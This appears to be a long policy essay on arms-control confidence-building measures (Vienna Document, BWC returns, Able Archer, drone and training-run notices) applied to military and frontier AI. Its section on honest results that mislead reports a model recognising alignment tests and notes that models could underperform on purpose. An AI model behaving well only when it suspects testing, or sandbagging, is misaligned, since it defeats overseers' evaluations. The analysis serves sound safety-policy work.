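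The fear is reasonable in a war, but Rosa Hernández records that Russia stopped receiving inspectors early in 2022, before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and gave Covid-19 as the reason. Neighbours could learn something from that change because Russia had taken part for decades, whereas they learn almost nothing from the silence of Uzbekistan, which is always silent. A declaration regime therefore becomes more useful with age, since a government that breaks a long habit has to explain why.

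Members meant to update the document every five years but last did so in 2011. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) says Russia has blocked every update since, including a package that Germany and 33 other states proposed in 2019. The other members, mostly allies or friendly neighbours, still carry out many of the measures among themselves, so the regime has survived best where war is least likely.

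A government drafting an AI declaration should also remember that it cannot take back information it has declared. The rival state keeps every form it receives and may one day become an enemy, so a field is safe to include only if sharing that information would still be safe after relations collapsed.

### The yearly forms on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. Britain had proposed on-site checks, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed them from the final text (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). In 1986 the members agreed to partly make up for the lack of inspections by submitting yearly reports, meant to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Experts designed the reporting forms in 1987, and the members expanded them in 1991.

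*BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists what members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) now report: their research laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, scientific publications, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. A cover page lets a government tick "Nothing to declare" or "Nothing new to declare" for each form. The returns are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year.

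Fewer than half the members filed in any year before 2021, but participation has grown. The United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025) records figures that Daniel Feakes, who heads the convention's small support unit, gave to a meeting in August 2025. A record 113 states had filed in 2024, and 102 had already filed in 2025. Between 2020 and 2025, the number that met the April deadline rose from 39 to 67, and the number that had never filed fell from 62 to 35. The 55 training events his unit had run since 2022 probably helped. The convention has 189 members, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), so even in the record year only about 60% filed.

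Few officials read the returns regularly. Feakes's unit polled about 60 people at a workshop for the national officials responsible for the forms. He warned that they were not a representative sample, but 29% never looked at other countries' returns, another 30% hardly did, and only 7% read them regularly. Shearer and colleagues, who interviewed 53 experts, point out that nobody has the job of analysing the returns on the members' behalf. Outsiders could analyse only 31 of the 104 returns from 2023, because the rest were not public. Returns cannot reassure a rival government that does not read them. More than three quarters of those polled thought that discussing the returns together would be worthwhile, which the European armies already do but the biologists do not.

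Feakes also told the meeting that the returns were "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". Arms controllers often reserve "declaration" for a statement that inspectors can check. The biological returns are declarations only in the looser sense of written statements that states exchange on a fixed schedule.

The forms have hardly changed since 1991, although biology has. A working group that decides by consensus has been negotiating improvements since 2023. In February 2026 its members could not even agree on whether to list past proposals, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in August Russia was still pressing the group to consider Russian ideas, including one on military laboratories abroad. The group's last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026.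 A form on AI that needed everyone's consent for each change would be out of date within a year or two. States would do better to agree on a few lasting questions and let technical staff revise the rest.

### False returns and true ones that nobody believed

The Soviet Union took part in the first round of yearly returns, in 1987, but disclosed nothing about the largest biological weapons programme in history. Its leaders had approved a huge expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the convention. By Leitenberg's account, it came to include 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, an organisation that was civilian in name. Some plants could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

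The director of one of the programme's main laboratories exposed it when he defected to Britain in October 1989. The forms played no part in exposing it. American and British leaders and officials raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew of the programme but kept denying it. In 1992, under American pressure, Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had run until that March.

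The case weakens the argument that long-running declarations are hard to fake because so many offices have to tell the same lie. Very few Soviet offices had to lie. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a paper from the US National Defense University, describes a programme classified above the nuclear one and known to few people even within the General Staff. Officials who filled in the declarations could have believed what they wrote. A company can likewise keep an unreleased AI model secret from most of its own staff, so a government's declaration on frontier AI could be false without anyone in the ministry knowing.

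A rival may also disbelieve a true declaration. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969 and let American and foreign journalists watch it destroy the stocks. In August 1972 four Soviet officials toured the former weapons laboratories, and their leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB went on telling Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued. From November 1969 until mid-1971 an FBI and army deception operation had also used a double agent to tell Moscow that the programme was still running in secret. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that this did not affect the Soviet decision to cheat. Even so, a government that wants a rival to believe its declarations has to make sure that its own intelligence services do not contradict them.

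### What armies could declare about AI

Miotto's article is the most detailed attempt to apply the Vienna Document to military AI. He considers only "narrow" AI, meaning programs that each do one kind of task, in the weapons the document already covers, such as tanks and combat aircraft. His scheme excludes warships, nuclear command and general-purpose models.

He thinks governments will not open their software to one another, for two reasons. First, a state that describes its system's failures or biases is telling an enemy how to beat it. He cites a precedent from cyber security, where states that distrust each other refuse to let the other side observe their exercises. Second, experts disagree on whether and how anyone can reliably test military AI to confirm that it behaves as its designers intended, so even a willing government could not be sure that what it declared about its software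 was true.

If a country starts flying self-navigating drones along its border, Miotto argues, its neighbours may care less about how well the navigation works than about why the drones are there and whether they mean a change of policy. A government can explain that without discussing code. He proposes that states add AI to the information they already share about defence planning. They would report their AI spending, research, purchases of AI-equipped weapons and new doctrines for using them, then discuss the reports at the existing meetings.

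He also wants states to demonstrate new types of AI-equipped weapons to each other, as the Vienna Document already requires for new types of major weapons. An army could show an armoured vehicle choosing its own route and explain what the older model could not do, without revealing the algorithm or the training data. His remaining proposals are for armed forces to explain malfunctions through their existing contact points, record incidents on the OSCE's communications network and discuss them at the yearly meeting.

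All of this would be voluntary, because Miotto does not expect members to amend the document while the war in Ukraine strains relations. There is a precedent for voluntary exchanges about software. Between 2013 and 2016 the OSCE's members adopted sixteen cyber measures, including exchanges on doctrines and strategies. The OSCE (2016) set out a yearly cycle for these exchanges, starting by the end of October 2014, and asked each government to combine its answers in a single submission. Governments described their policies and organisations without showing any code.

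Miotto is persuasive about what governments will refuse, but his alternative has gaps. An army can change what a drone does overnight with a software update, and the declared hardware will look the same afterwards. Budgets are harder to interpret than he suggests, since a ministry can book the same software under logistics, intelligence or weapons, and two countries' totals may not measure the same thing. In demonstrations, an army will show the systems that work. It may even choose the ones that frighten its neighbours, and Miotto himself expects states to use such occasions to display their advances.

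In the example of a drone that strays across a border, the neighbour wants to know why it was flying and whether this kind of drone often gets lost. A government could help answer the second question without revealing its software by describing how it tests such drones before using them. It would list the stages of testing, say who has to approve the result and state whether an update triggers a new test. Miotto leaves out testing practice, though it may be the most useful thing an army could declare at little risk.

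### What a declaration on frontier models could contain

For frontier AI, a declaration would consist mostly of testing practice. A useful return would have to explain four things.

The easiest thing for a state to declare is which dangers its developers test for. Most developers of frontier models test whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, whether it can carry out cyberattacks, and whether it deceives people or resists control. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI adds harmful manipulation. A rival would look for omissions, because if a country's developers never test for loss of control, other governments have reason to worry, whatever the scores on the other tests.

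Readers also need to know who does the testing and what access they have. Company staff know the model best but have the most to lose from a bad result. Outside testers are more independent, but they may get only a few days with the model, or only a version that refuses dangerous requests. Measuring what a model can do generally requires a version without those refusals, because a thief or a skilled attacker might remove them.

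The stage at which developers test a model matters more to a rival government than to a customer. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and a rival that fears a sudden lead cares most about such models. A declaration that covered only tests before public release would leave them out. A fuller one would state whether developers test during training, before internal use, before release and after major updates.

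The hardest field in a government's return is the one for the test result that would stop a release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. In practice, a company that finds a dangerous capability usually adds safeguards and then releases the model, so the finding often only delays the release. Thresholds may also be vague, and companies can rewrite their own. The return could partly fix this by naming the official or board that decides whether a release goes ahead, and by reporting each change to a threshold with the reason for it.

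### What the main players already publish

Governments could build on existing practice. The large American developers publish safety frameworks, and a system card with most major models. A California law enacted in September 2025 required large developers to publish a framework, review it every year and summarise their risk assessments when they released a new model. They could redact trade secrets or security-sensitive details, but had to describe what kind of information they had removed and why. That rule would suit a declaration between states, since readers would at least know roughly how much information was missing and what kind.

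The US government publishes less about frontier models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some of them under voluntary agreements with companies. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons describes the tests and senior reviews such a weapon must go through, but the results stay secret.

In the European Union, developers of the largest models must test them for serious risks. Those that have signed the code of practice send reports on each model to the Commission's AI Office. Regulators therefore see much more than the public does, as governments would in a confidential exchange between states. This reporting system is the most developed in Europe, but it does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which the EU's AI Act exempts. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute publishes much of its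 testing of companies' models.

In China, by contrast, developers must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering many generative AI services to the public, and the regulator publishes lists of the services that have filed. A 2024 technical standard called for developers to test with at least 1,000 questions drawn from a test bank and reach a pass rate of at least 90%. Most of the risks it covers concern political content, discrimination and personal rights. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory is closer to Western practice. In 2025 it published a framework with warning lines and red lines for frontier models, and tested models for deception, self-copying, and the ability to help with biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. China's armed forces have published much less than the Pentagon about how they test AI.

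A common form would quickly expose such differences. If a Chinese and an American official both wrote "safety testing before release", the first might mean a check on political content and the second a check on weapons knowledge. The list of dangers would therefore have to come before any field for results.

Even friendly governments have found their tests hard to compare. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. An international network of such institutes also began joint exercises that year, starting with a Meta model that anyone could download. Testers found that small differences in method could change the results. In 2025 the network moved on to AI agents, testing whether they leaked sensitive data or helped with fraud and cyberattacks. China did not take part in these exercises. One advantage of such exercises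 for rivals is that partners can develop a common method on an open model, which none of them has to protect.

Testing another country's models without its consent gives a different impression. In September 2025 the American center published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek weaker and less secure than American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average twelve times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. The findings may well have been right, but the US government presented them partly as a reason to prefer American products, and a Chinese reader could hardly take the evaluation as an effort to build confidence.

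### Promises that cost little

The simplest declaration is a statement of policy. In Lima in November 2024, for example, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A hostile government could make this statement as readily as a peaceful one, because no leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war.

The statement also leaves much unspecified. A president who has six minutes to respond to a warning that a machine has produced, ranked and explained is still formally in control, as the crew of the *Vincennes* was. The statement would be more informative if each government added which steps before the decision it lets machines take, and what a commander sees besides the machine's conclusion.

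A later promise is even weaker. After President Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. China's account said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Without a text, neither side can cite wording that the other has broken, and officials who were not in the room cannot tell whether "involved" means approving each strike or switching a system on.

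Even a written promise that is easy to make gives officials inside a government something to cite when a weapons programme starts to depart from it, and makes a later breach easier to recognise. To be useful in this way, the promise has to be specific enough that some conduct would clearly violate it. "A named officer approves each target" meets that standard, but almost any conduct would be consistent with "humans remain in control".

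### Honest results that mislead

A government could truthfully report that its developers tested a model a thousand times and never saw it deceive anyone, and a rival could still be wrong to relax, because some models now recognise tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases.

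Test results can be much weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested. If testers run 1,000 independent trials and see no bad behaviour, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing none would be under 5%. But if the model suspects a test in 960 of those trials and always behaves well when it does, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. With no failures in those 40, testers can be 95% confident only that the rate of bad behaviour when the model thinks the situation is real is below about 7%.

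That is the worst case, because a model that suspects a test may still behave as it would otherwise. Or it may be just as suspicious during ordinary work, in which case the trials are a fair sample. Testers often cannot tell which of these is true. Tests of ability have a related weakness, since a model could hold back. Even if it doesn't, the tests show only what testers managed to get out of it, and a more skilful attacker might get more.

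If a model that a government declared safe later does harm, a rival cannot easily tell whether the government lied or the model fooled its testers, and a suspicious official will assume the government lied. Governments can lower that risk by declaring the limits of their tests along with the results, including how often the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. A declaration that admits such limits is also slightly more convincing than a clean score, because a government that only wanted to look good would leave them out.

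### A sample form

The draft below puts these fields on one page. "Safe" means a government could publish the answer. "Sensitive" means it could share the answer privately with the other parties, probably after some negotiation. "Too revealing" means governments should agree to leave the information out, so that nobody reads its absence as concealment. The ratings are judgements, and a weaker state might well move some fields to a stricter category.

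| Field | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Country, year covered, office responsible, named contact for questions | Safe | Gives the reader someone to ask |
| Changes since last year, or "no change", confirmed field by field | Safe | Separates a real "nothing new" from a blank |
| **Military AI** | | |
| Decisions that a person must take, and the rank or office of that person | Safe | Cheap to state, but specific enough to break |
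| Published doctrine that covers AI, with texts | Safe | Already public |
| Total research spending on military AI, with the method of counting | Safe | A national total shows the trend and hides single programmes |
| New types of major weapon that use AI, and the tasks it performs | Sensitive | Reveals where the armed forces are heading |
| Stages of testing before use, who approves, and whether updates need a new test | Safe | Useful against accidents and of little help to an attacker |
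| Number of programmes delayed or changed after a failed test | Sensitive | Makes the testing rules believable, but may embarrass the armed forces |
| Failure rates and the conditions that cause failure | Too revealing | Tells an enemy how to defeat the system |
| **Frontier AI** | | |
| Number of models above an agreed size, including those in internal use only | Sensitive | Shows whether a sudden lead is possible; companies will object |
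| Dangers tested for | Safe | Developers publish much of this already |
| Who tests, for how long and with what access | Safe | Shows how independent the tests are |
| Stages at which tests take place | Safe | Shows whether unreleased models go untested |
| Result that stops or delays use, and who decides | Safe | Developers already publish thresholds |
| Any model that crossed a threshold, and what happened next | Sensitive | The best evidence that the rules work, and a hint about capabilities |
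| How often models seemed to recognise a test | Safe | Tells the reader how far to trust the other results |
| Test questions, and methods that drew out dangerous abilities | Too revealing | Helps weapon-makers, and lets developers train a model to pass |
| Model weights and training data | Too revealing | The recipient would have the model, or much of what it takes to build one |

The sensitive fields, on failed tests and crossed thresholds, would reassure other states most because their answers are harder to invent. A reader can ask what the delay was and compare the reply with budgets, contracts and later news. A new regime might begin with the safe fields for a year or two, then add the two sensitive ones once both sides have seen that their answers are not used in hostile speeches or export rules.

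Each party should also name the people who will read the other parties' forms, and give them a deadline for sending written questions. The poll of biological weapons officials suggests that otherwise the forms will sit unused in a database. With only two or three parties, a yearly meeting to discuss the answers would take a few days.

In the frontier section, the government would vouch for what companies had told it. It could require a company executive to sign each answer, which would at least give someone inside the firm a reason to check it. Some fields will also go out of date quickly. Leading developers release new models several times a year, so a count of models could be wrong within weeks of the deadline. Governments could agree to correct such fields within thirty days of a change, the limit California set for companies that alter their published frameworks.

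## Giving notice of exercises and letting others watch

Governments use notification, which means advance notice of a particular activity, and invite foreign officers to watch, so that a neighbour can know why tanks are moving towards the border this week. Yearly declarations don't provide that information.

Exercises frighten neighbours because armies have to practise what they would do in a war. They call up reserves, move units forward, issue ammunition and send the messages that would order an attack. From across the border, an exercise looks much like preparation for an attack, and an army that wants surprise can exploit this. The Soviet Union and its allies held manoeuvres in and around Czechoslovakia in the months before they invaded it in August 1968. Egypt disguised its preparations to cross the Suez Canal in October 1973 as an exercise.

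### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO staff officers held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It came at a tense time, two months after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard and shortly before the United States was due to station new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. NATO had also changed the exercise, according to a British intelligence report quoted by the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington institute that gets secret records released. Staff used new message formats, and preliminary messages moved forces, on paper, from normal readiness to general alert, whereas in earlier years the forces had started at general alert. Some aircrews also taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

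American analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had seen no real danger of war during NATO's exercise Able Archer 83. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews the work of American spy agencies, disagreed and wrote that the exercise might have put relations on a "hair trigger". *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) summarises the board's evidence, which came from hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. Soviet and allied forces made more than 36 intelligence flights, stopped all other military flying from 4 to 10 November, and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from stores to the units that would fire them. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who ran American air force intelligence in Europe, saw signs of the alert and chose not to respond in kind, a decision the board called "fortuitous,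 if ill-informed".

Miles's 2020 article *The War Scare That Wasn't* used the archives of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to reach the opposite conclusion. East German officers knew the script beforehand and reported that the nuclear phase reflected the aims of the exercise rather than NATO's view of the world. An East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear circuits and believed they would recognise a real order. The Pact's alert ended on 9 November, the day the script turned to nuclear use, when a disguised attack would have been most likely. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's top committee, next met on 15 November and discussed only domestic business.

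Miles is persuasive about the political leaders, but his case is weaker for the armed forces. He accepts that some missile units raised their readiness, though he says commanders told the crews this was because of a national holiday. The National Security Archive (2018) cites a Soviet officer who recalled that his and other nuclear forces went on combat alert while the chief of the General Staff followed the exercise constantly. It found no evidence that a launch was imminent. Both accounts could be right if commanders were nervous while the Politburo stayed calm. In that case, the worst danger was that the West would respond with an alert of its own. Two CIA officials who reviewed the episode conceded that another officer in Perroots's place might have recommended a precautionary alert, with potentially serious consequences.

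If Miles is right, spying reassured Moscow, which had a well-placed agent, could listen to the relevant radio circuits, and had watched the same exercise for years. A government without those advantages has to rely on its rival's announcements, which it will trust less than its own spies. The Americans tried to signal that the exercise was harmless by keeping President Reagan, the vice president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of it. By March 1984 some in American intelligence thought it wise to warn Moscow of future nuclear exercises, and in 1989 the two governments agreed to give each other 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers.

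### What the Vienna rules require

The European rules would not have required notice of Able Archer, then or now, because they cover troops in the field, not staff officers sending messages. Under the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, a government must notify all other members in writing at least 42 days before any field activity that reaches one of the levels in the first column below. The forces must be part of a single activity under one operational command and include a division or at least two brigades or regiments.

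| Forces taking part | Notice from | Observers from | No more than one in three years above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 | 40,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 | 900 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Artillery, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 mm or more | 250 | 250 | 900 |
| Troops landing by sea, helicopter or parachute | 3,000 | 3,500 | none |

The notice gives the purpose, dates and area of the exercise, the headquarters in charge, and the numbers of troops and major weapons. Each November, governments also exchange calendars of the exercises they plan for the following year, so a neighbour can see whether an activity was listed.

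If an exercise is above the higher level, the host must invite every other member to send up to two observers. Officers brief the observers, show them the plan on a map and take them to see the main forces. The observers may bring binoculars and cameras, which the host can examine first. The host may also keep observers away from sensitive sites. They see enough to judge whether the exercise resembles its description, but they have no right to move around freely.

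A government that doubts a notice, or has received none, can request an inspection of a particular area. Its team of up to four must be able to enter the country within 36 hours of the request, and then has 48 hours to look round from the ground, the air or both. The host can close sensitive points to the inspectors, but it can refuse the inspection only if it has already received three that year, or one from the same member. That comes to at most six days of inspection a year, even for Russia, where the rules cover the large area west of the Urals. Members rush to use these inspections early in the year, so a government that becomes worried in September may find none left. Evaluation visits, which check the yearly data on units, have a separate quota of one for every 60 units, up to 15 a year. Between 1992 and 2012 the members carried out about 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year.

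A government can also ask another to explain any unusual and unscheduled military activity that worries it. The other has 48 hours to reply, after which the first can call a meeting. This rule has no minimum number of troops, so a government can't avoid it by sending fewer. But a government can decline to answer, as Russia did when Ukraine asked about the Russian forces on its border in February 2022.

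### Americans near Minsk

The Stockholm Document of 1986 established the right to inspect. Soviet officials had called foreign inspection a cover for espionage for decades, and the talks in Stockholm lasted 33 months. They succeeded after Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, came in August 1986 to say that his country would accept inspectors. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that Moscow had never before agreed to automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory. Negotiators spent some of the last weeks arguing about whose aircraft the inspectors would use, since a foreign plane could carry hidden sensors, and agreed that the host would supply it.

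In late August 1987 four American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, the first such inspection on Soviet soil. British and Soviet teams also carried out inspections before the end of the year. Akhromeyev's part in the decision to allow inspections probably made it more convincing abroad, because the generals had the most to hide and he, their chief, had publicly accepted the risk. When the two superpowers signed the much more intrusive treaty on intermediate-range missiles that December, their officers had already hosted inspectors and learned how much an inspection revealed.

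### Notice of missile launches

In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area, and goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices in both capitals. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* includes the treaty text. For a submarine launch, the notice gives only a quadrant of an ocean or a body of water, so it does not reveal the submarine's position. A notice stays valid for four days in case the launch is delayed.

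Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) records that the United States and Russia still notify each other of missile launches. Russia and China have a similar agreement, as do India and Pakistan. The American and Russian arrangement has outlived most of the arms control treaties around it. It requires little of either side, since the other's satellites would detect the launch anyway and the notice gives an attacker no useful information. A missing notice is also obvious within minutes. China told the United States in advance about a missile test over the Pacific in September 2024, although no agreement obliged it to.

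The agreement did not prevent the alarm over the Norwegian rocket in 1995, because it covered neither Norway nor research rockets. A notice system reassures states only about the activities its drafters anticipated.

### How exercises slip under the thresholds

The Vienna rules make an exception for exercises that test readiness by giving the troops involved no warning. Since the usual 42 days' notice would spoil the test, the government need only notify other members when the troops start moving, and need not invite observers unless the activity lasts more than 72 hours. Russia revived these snap exercises in 2013. On 26 February 2014, President Putin ordered one involving about 150,000 troops while Russian soldiers without insignia were taking control of Crimea. PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, suggested that Moscow could ease Western concerns by being more open about snap exercises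 and allowing full observation of its major exercises, neither of which would need a new agreement.

The other method is to report one large exercise as several small ones. Russia and Belarus normally hold Zapad ("West") every four years.

| Zapad | Troops declared | Other figures for the whole exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about 12,000 | 70,000 to 90,000, by Western analysts' estimates |
| 2017 | 12,700 | about 40,000 to 100,000, by Western estimates |
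| 2021 | 12,800 in Belarus | 200,000, by Russia's own public count |
| 2025 | about 7,000 in Belarus | 100,000, by President Putin's count |

The troop figure given for the 2017 exercise was high enough to require notice but 300 below the level at which observers must be invited. Russia could defend it because the rules count only a single activity under one command, so drills held on the same dates by airborne troops, the navy or air defence units under other headquarters counted as separate exercises. Such a claim is hard to disprove because nobody agrees on which soldiers belonged to the exercise, which is why estimates vary so widely. Part of the gap has an innocent explanation. The public totals for 2021 and 2025 include units far from Europe, where the rules do not apply, and governments like to impress their own citizens with large numbers. Russian officials likewise complain that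 NATO counts linked exercises separately.

The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) reports that a draft resolution that year called for lower thresholds. Members also agreed that a country holding no exercise above the threshold in a given year would announce its largest exercise below it. Both ideas help a little, but if exercises of 5,000 troops required observers, a government that wanted none could declare several exercises of 4,900. It would help more to count together all the forces that train in the same region in the same week, whoever commands them. Under that rule, the parts of Zapad 2017 would have counted as one exercise.

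Belarus has sometimes invited foreign observers to exercises without being obliged to. American officers attended part of Zapad 2025 there, when most of NATO had little contact with the Belarusian army. They could see how the units in front of them behaved, but not the drills elsewhere.

### A threshold for drones

Notice rules for exercises involving military AI need to count drones as well as troops, because a few dozen soldiers can fly hundreds of drones. Suppose two neighbours agree to announce any exercise in which more than a set number of drones capable of autonomous flight or targeting take off within 200 kilometres of their border. To choose that number, they need to know how many such drones their units fly there in an ordinary week and how many would make a surprise attack dangerous. Say these are 360 and 1,000 (all figures here are invented). The threshold has to be above 360,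 or routine flying will trigger notices every week and people will stop reading them. It also has to be below 1,000, or a dangerous number of drones could fly without notice.

The threshold for giving notice also has to leave room for error, because each side will check the other mainly by radar. Suppose a radar count can be wrong by 25% in either direction. With a threshold of 600, an honest host flying just under 600 could appear to fly almost 750, so its neighbour should complain only when the count reaches 750. A host that secretly flies 1,000 will always show up as at least 750, so the neighbour will catch it. With a threshold of 700, an honest host could appear to fly almost 875, and a neighbour that waited for a count of 875 might miss an exercise of 1,000.

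In general, if *D* is the dangerous number and *e* the possible error, the highest threshold that works is *D*(1 − *e*)/(1 + *e*). When *D* is 1,000, an error of 40% gives a threshold of about 430, which is still above the ordinary 360. An error of 50% gives 333, which is below 360, so no threshold can separate a hidden attack force from routine training. Observers can reduce the error by counting launchers, control stations and crews on the ground.

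Suppose a host plans to fly 900 drones on top of the usual 360 and copies the Zapad method, splitting them into five exercises of 180 under five commands. Under the Vienna wording, it might not have to give notice. If the rule adds up every counted drone that flies in the zone within seven days, the total is 1,260 and the host has to announce it. The host could still spread the exercises over five weeks without giving notice, but it would then fly only 540 drones in any week, far below the number its neighbour feared.

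Drones hidden in crates are a bigger problem. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones that it had hidden in lorries and launched close to the runways, and Russia would have had no warning under any rule about exercises. A threshold for drones in the air addresses the risk that an exercise will be mistaken for an attack, but it does little against an attacker who holds no exercise first.

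The parties would also have to agree which drones count, since nobody can tell from outside whether an aircraft is choosing its own targets. Negotiators of the second strategic arms limitation treaty (SALT II), which was signed in 1979 but never entered into force, faced a similar problem because satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried. They agreed that once a country had tested a type of missile with several separately aimed warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. States could likewise count every drone of a type once its owner had used any of them autonomously. Their armed forces would resist, because one experiment would bring a whole fleet under the rule.

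Observers could learn things that radar cannot show. They could ask the host to cut the radio link to one drone and see whether it turns back, circles or carries on. They could also compare the number of operators with the host's declared policy. Suppose the host has declared that a person approves every attack, and 40 operators control 600 drones that all reach their targets within five minutes. If each approval takes 30 seconds, the operators can approve 400 attacks in that time. The other 200 have either no approval or a hurried one, and an observer can ask which. Miotto leaves observation out of his proposals because he expects governments to find it too intrusive. An army that finds it too intrusive could start by giving notice alone, or invite observers for one agreed day.

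### Weapons near a border and weapons on show

A permanent deployment may worry a neighbour more than an exercise that ends on a known date. States could give notice when they station an AI-equipped weapon of an agreed type within a set distance of a border for more than, say, 30 days. The neighbour could check by counting launchers, vehicles and shelters in satellite images, and its border guards would hear drones.

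States could easily evade the rule in two ways. First, an army can replace each unit after 29 days, so that the weapons never leave although no unit stays. PIR Center has asked for better information about such rotating forces, with NATO's units in eastern Europe in mind, so Russia might favour a rule that counts the weapons in place, whichever unit owns them. Second, a software update can change what drones already at the border do, which is harder for a rule to cover. States would have to give notice when commanders change what the weapons are allowed to do, such as firing without a person's approval, and only the owner would know of the change. If a particular deployment raised concern, neighbours in Europe could use the existing rule on unusual activities to ask for an explanation within 48 hours.

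The requirement to demonstrate new weapons has no numerical threshold. Under paragraph 31 of the Vienna Document, which the members reworded in an OSCE decision, the first country to deploy a new type of major weapon in the area must show it to the others within a year. *Stars and Stripes' US showcases its new weaponry for 28 countries, including Russia (2018)* describes a day at the Grafenwoehr training area in Germany, attended by Russian representatives, where the US Army fired a new armoured vehicle's gun and put a mobile rocket launcher, the HIMARS, on static display. Four years later Ukraine was firing HIMARS rockets at Russian depots. Visitors can learn little from a parked launcher that would help them counter it, which is probably why the Americans were willing to show it.

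Paragraph 31 requires a demonstration only for a new type of weapon, and a tank with new software is still the same type of tank. An army could therefore put autonomous targeting into every vehicle it owns without having to demonstrate it. States could close this gap by requiring a demonstration the first time a weapon in service can drive itself in combat or select a target. Observers could confirm what they saw the weapon do, but only the owner would know what else it can do. The owner could also delay the demonstration for years by calling each deployment a trial. Paragraph 31 also binds only the first country to deploy a type. That makes sense for tanks, which are much alike whoever buys them, but two armies can train the same drone to behave quite differently.

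### Large training runs and dangerous releases

People can count the arithmetic operations used to train a frontier model. Under European Union law, a developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report to the government from 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Governments could share such reports with one another above a higher threshold, such as 10²⁷. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach that threshold, so a notice on the first day of training would give a rival almost four months' warning of the model.

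A notice of a training run could be modeled on the launch agreement and leave out most of what a competitor would want to know. It might give the month the run began, a broad range for its size and a rough finishing date, without naming the site or the company. Even so, in a country with only a few leading developers, a rival would often guess whose model it was.

A company could also use the Zapad method here by training several models just below the limit and combining them, continuing an older model in stages, or using one model to produce training material for another. As with the drones, the remedy is to count all the computation together, including what went into earlier stages and generated data. But the company itself keeps the records of that total. Its own government could inspect them, while a foreign government would have to trust the result or ask for access that few companies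 would grant. More efficient training methods would also make a fixed limit obsolete within a few years.

Notice of a military exercise explains activity that might otherwise look like a threat, but notice of an AI training run may confirm a rival's fear that its competitor is about to become stronger. Announcing a run helps only if the truth is less alarming than what the rival would otherwise imagine. For example, a state that learned of one run of ordinary size might relax if it had pictured a secret project ten times larger.

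Notice before the release of a model with strong hacking ability would give defenders time to prepare. The parties might agree on a set of practice networks and require notice if a model broke into at least half of them without human help. The developer's government could repeat the test, and so could anyone once the model was public. Before release, though, a developer could deliberately stay under the limit by giving the model less time, fewer tools or poor instructions, so the rules would have to set a minimum effort for testing. A government that kept such a model for its intelligence service would owe no notice, because it would never release the model. To cover that case, the duty to give notice would have to begin when a model first reached the limit, and an intelligence service would be unlikely to agree to that.

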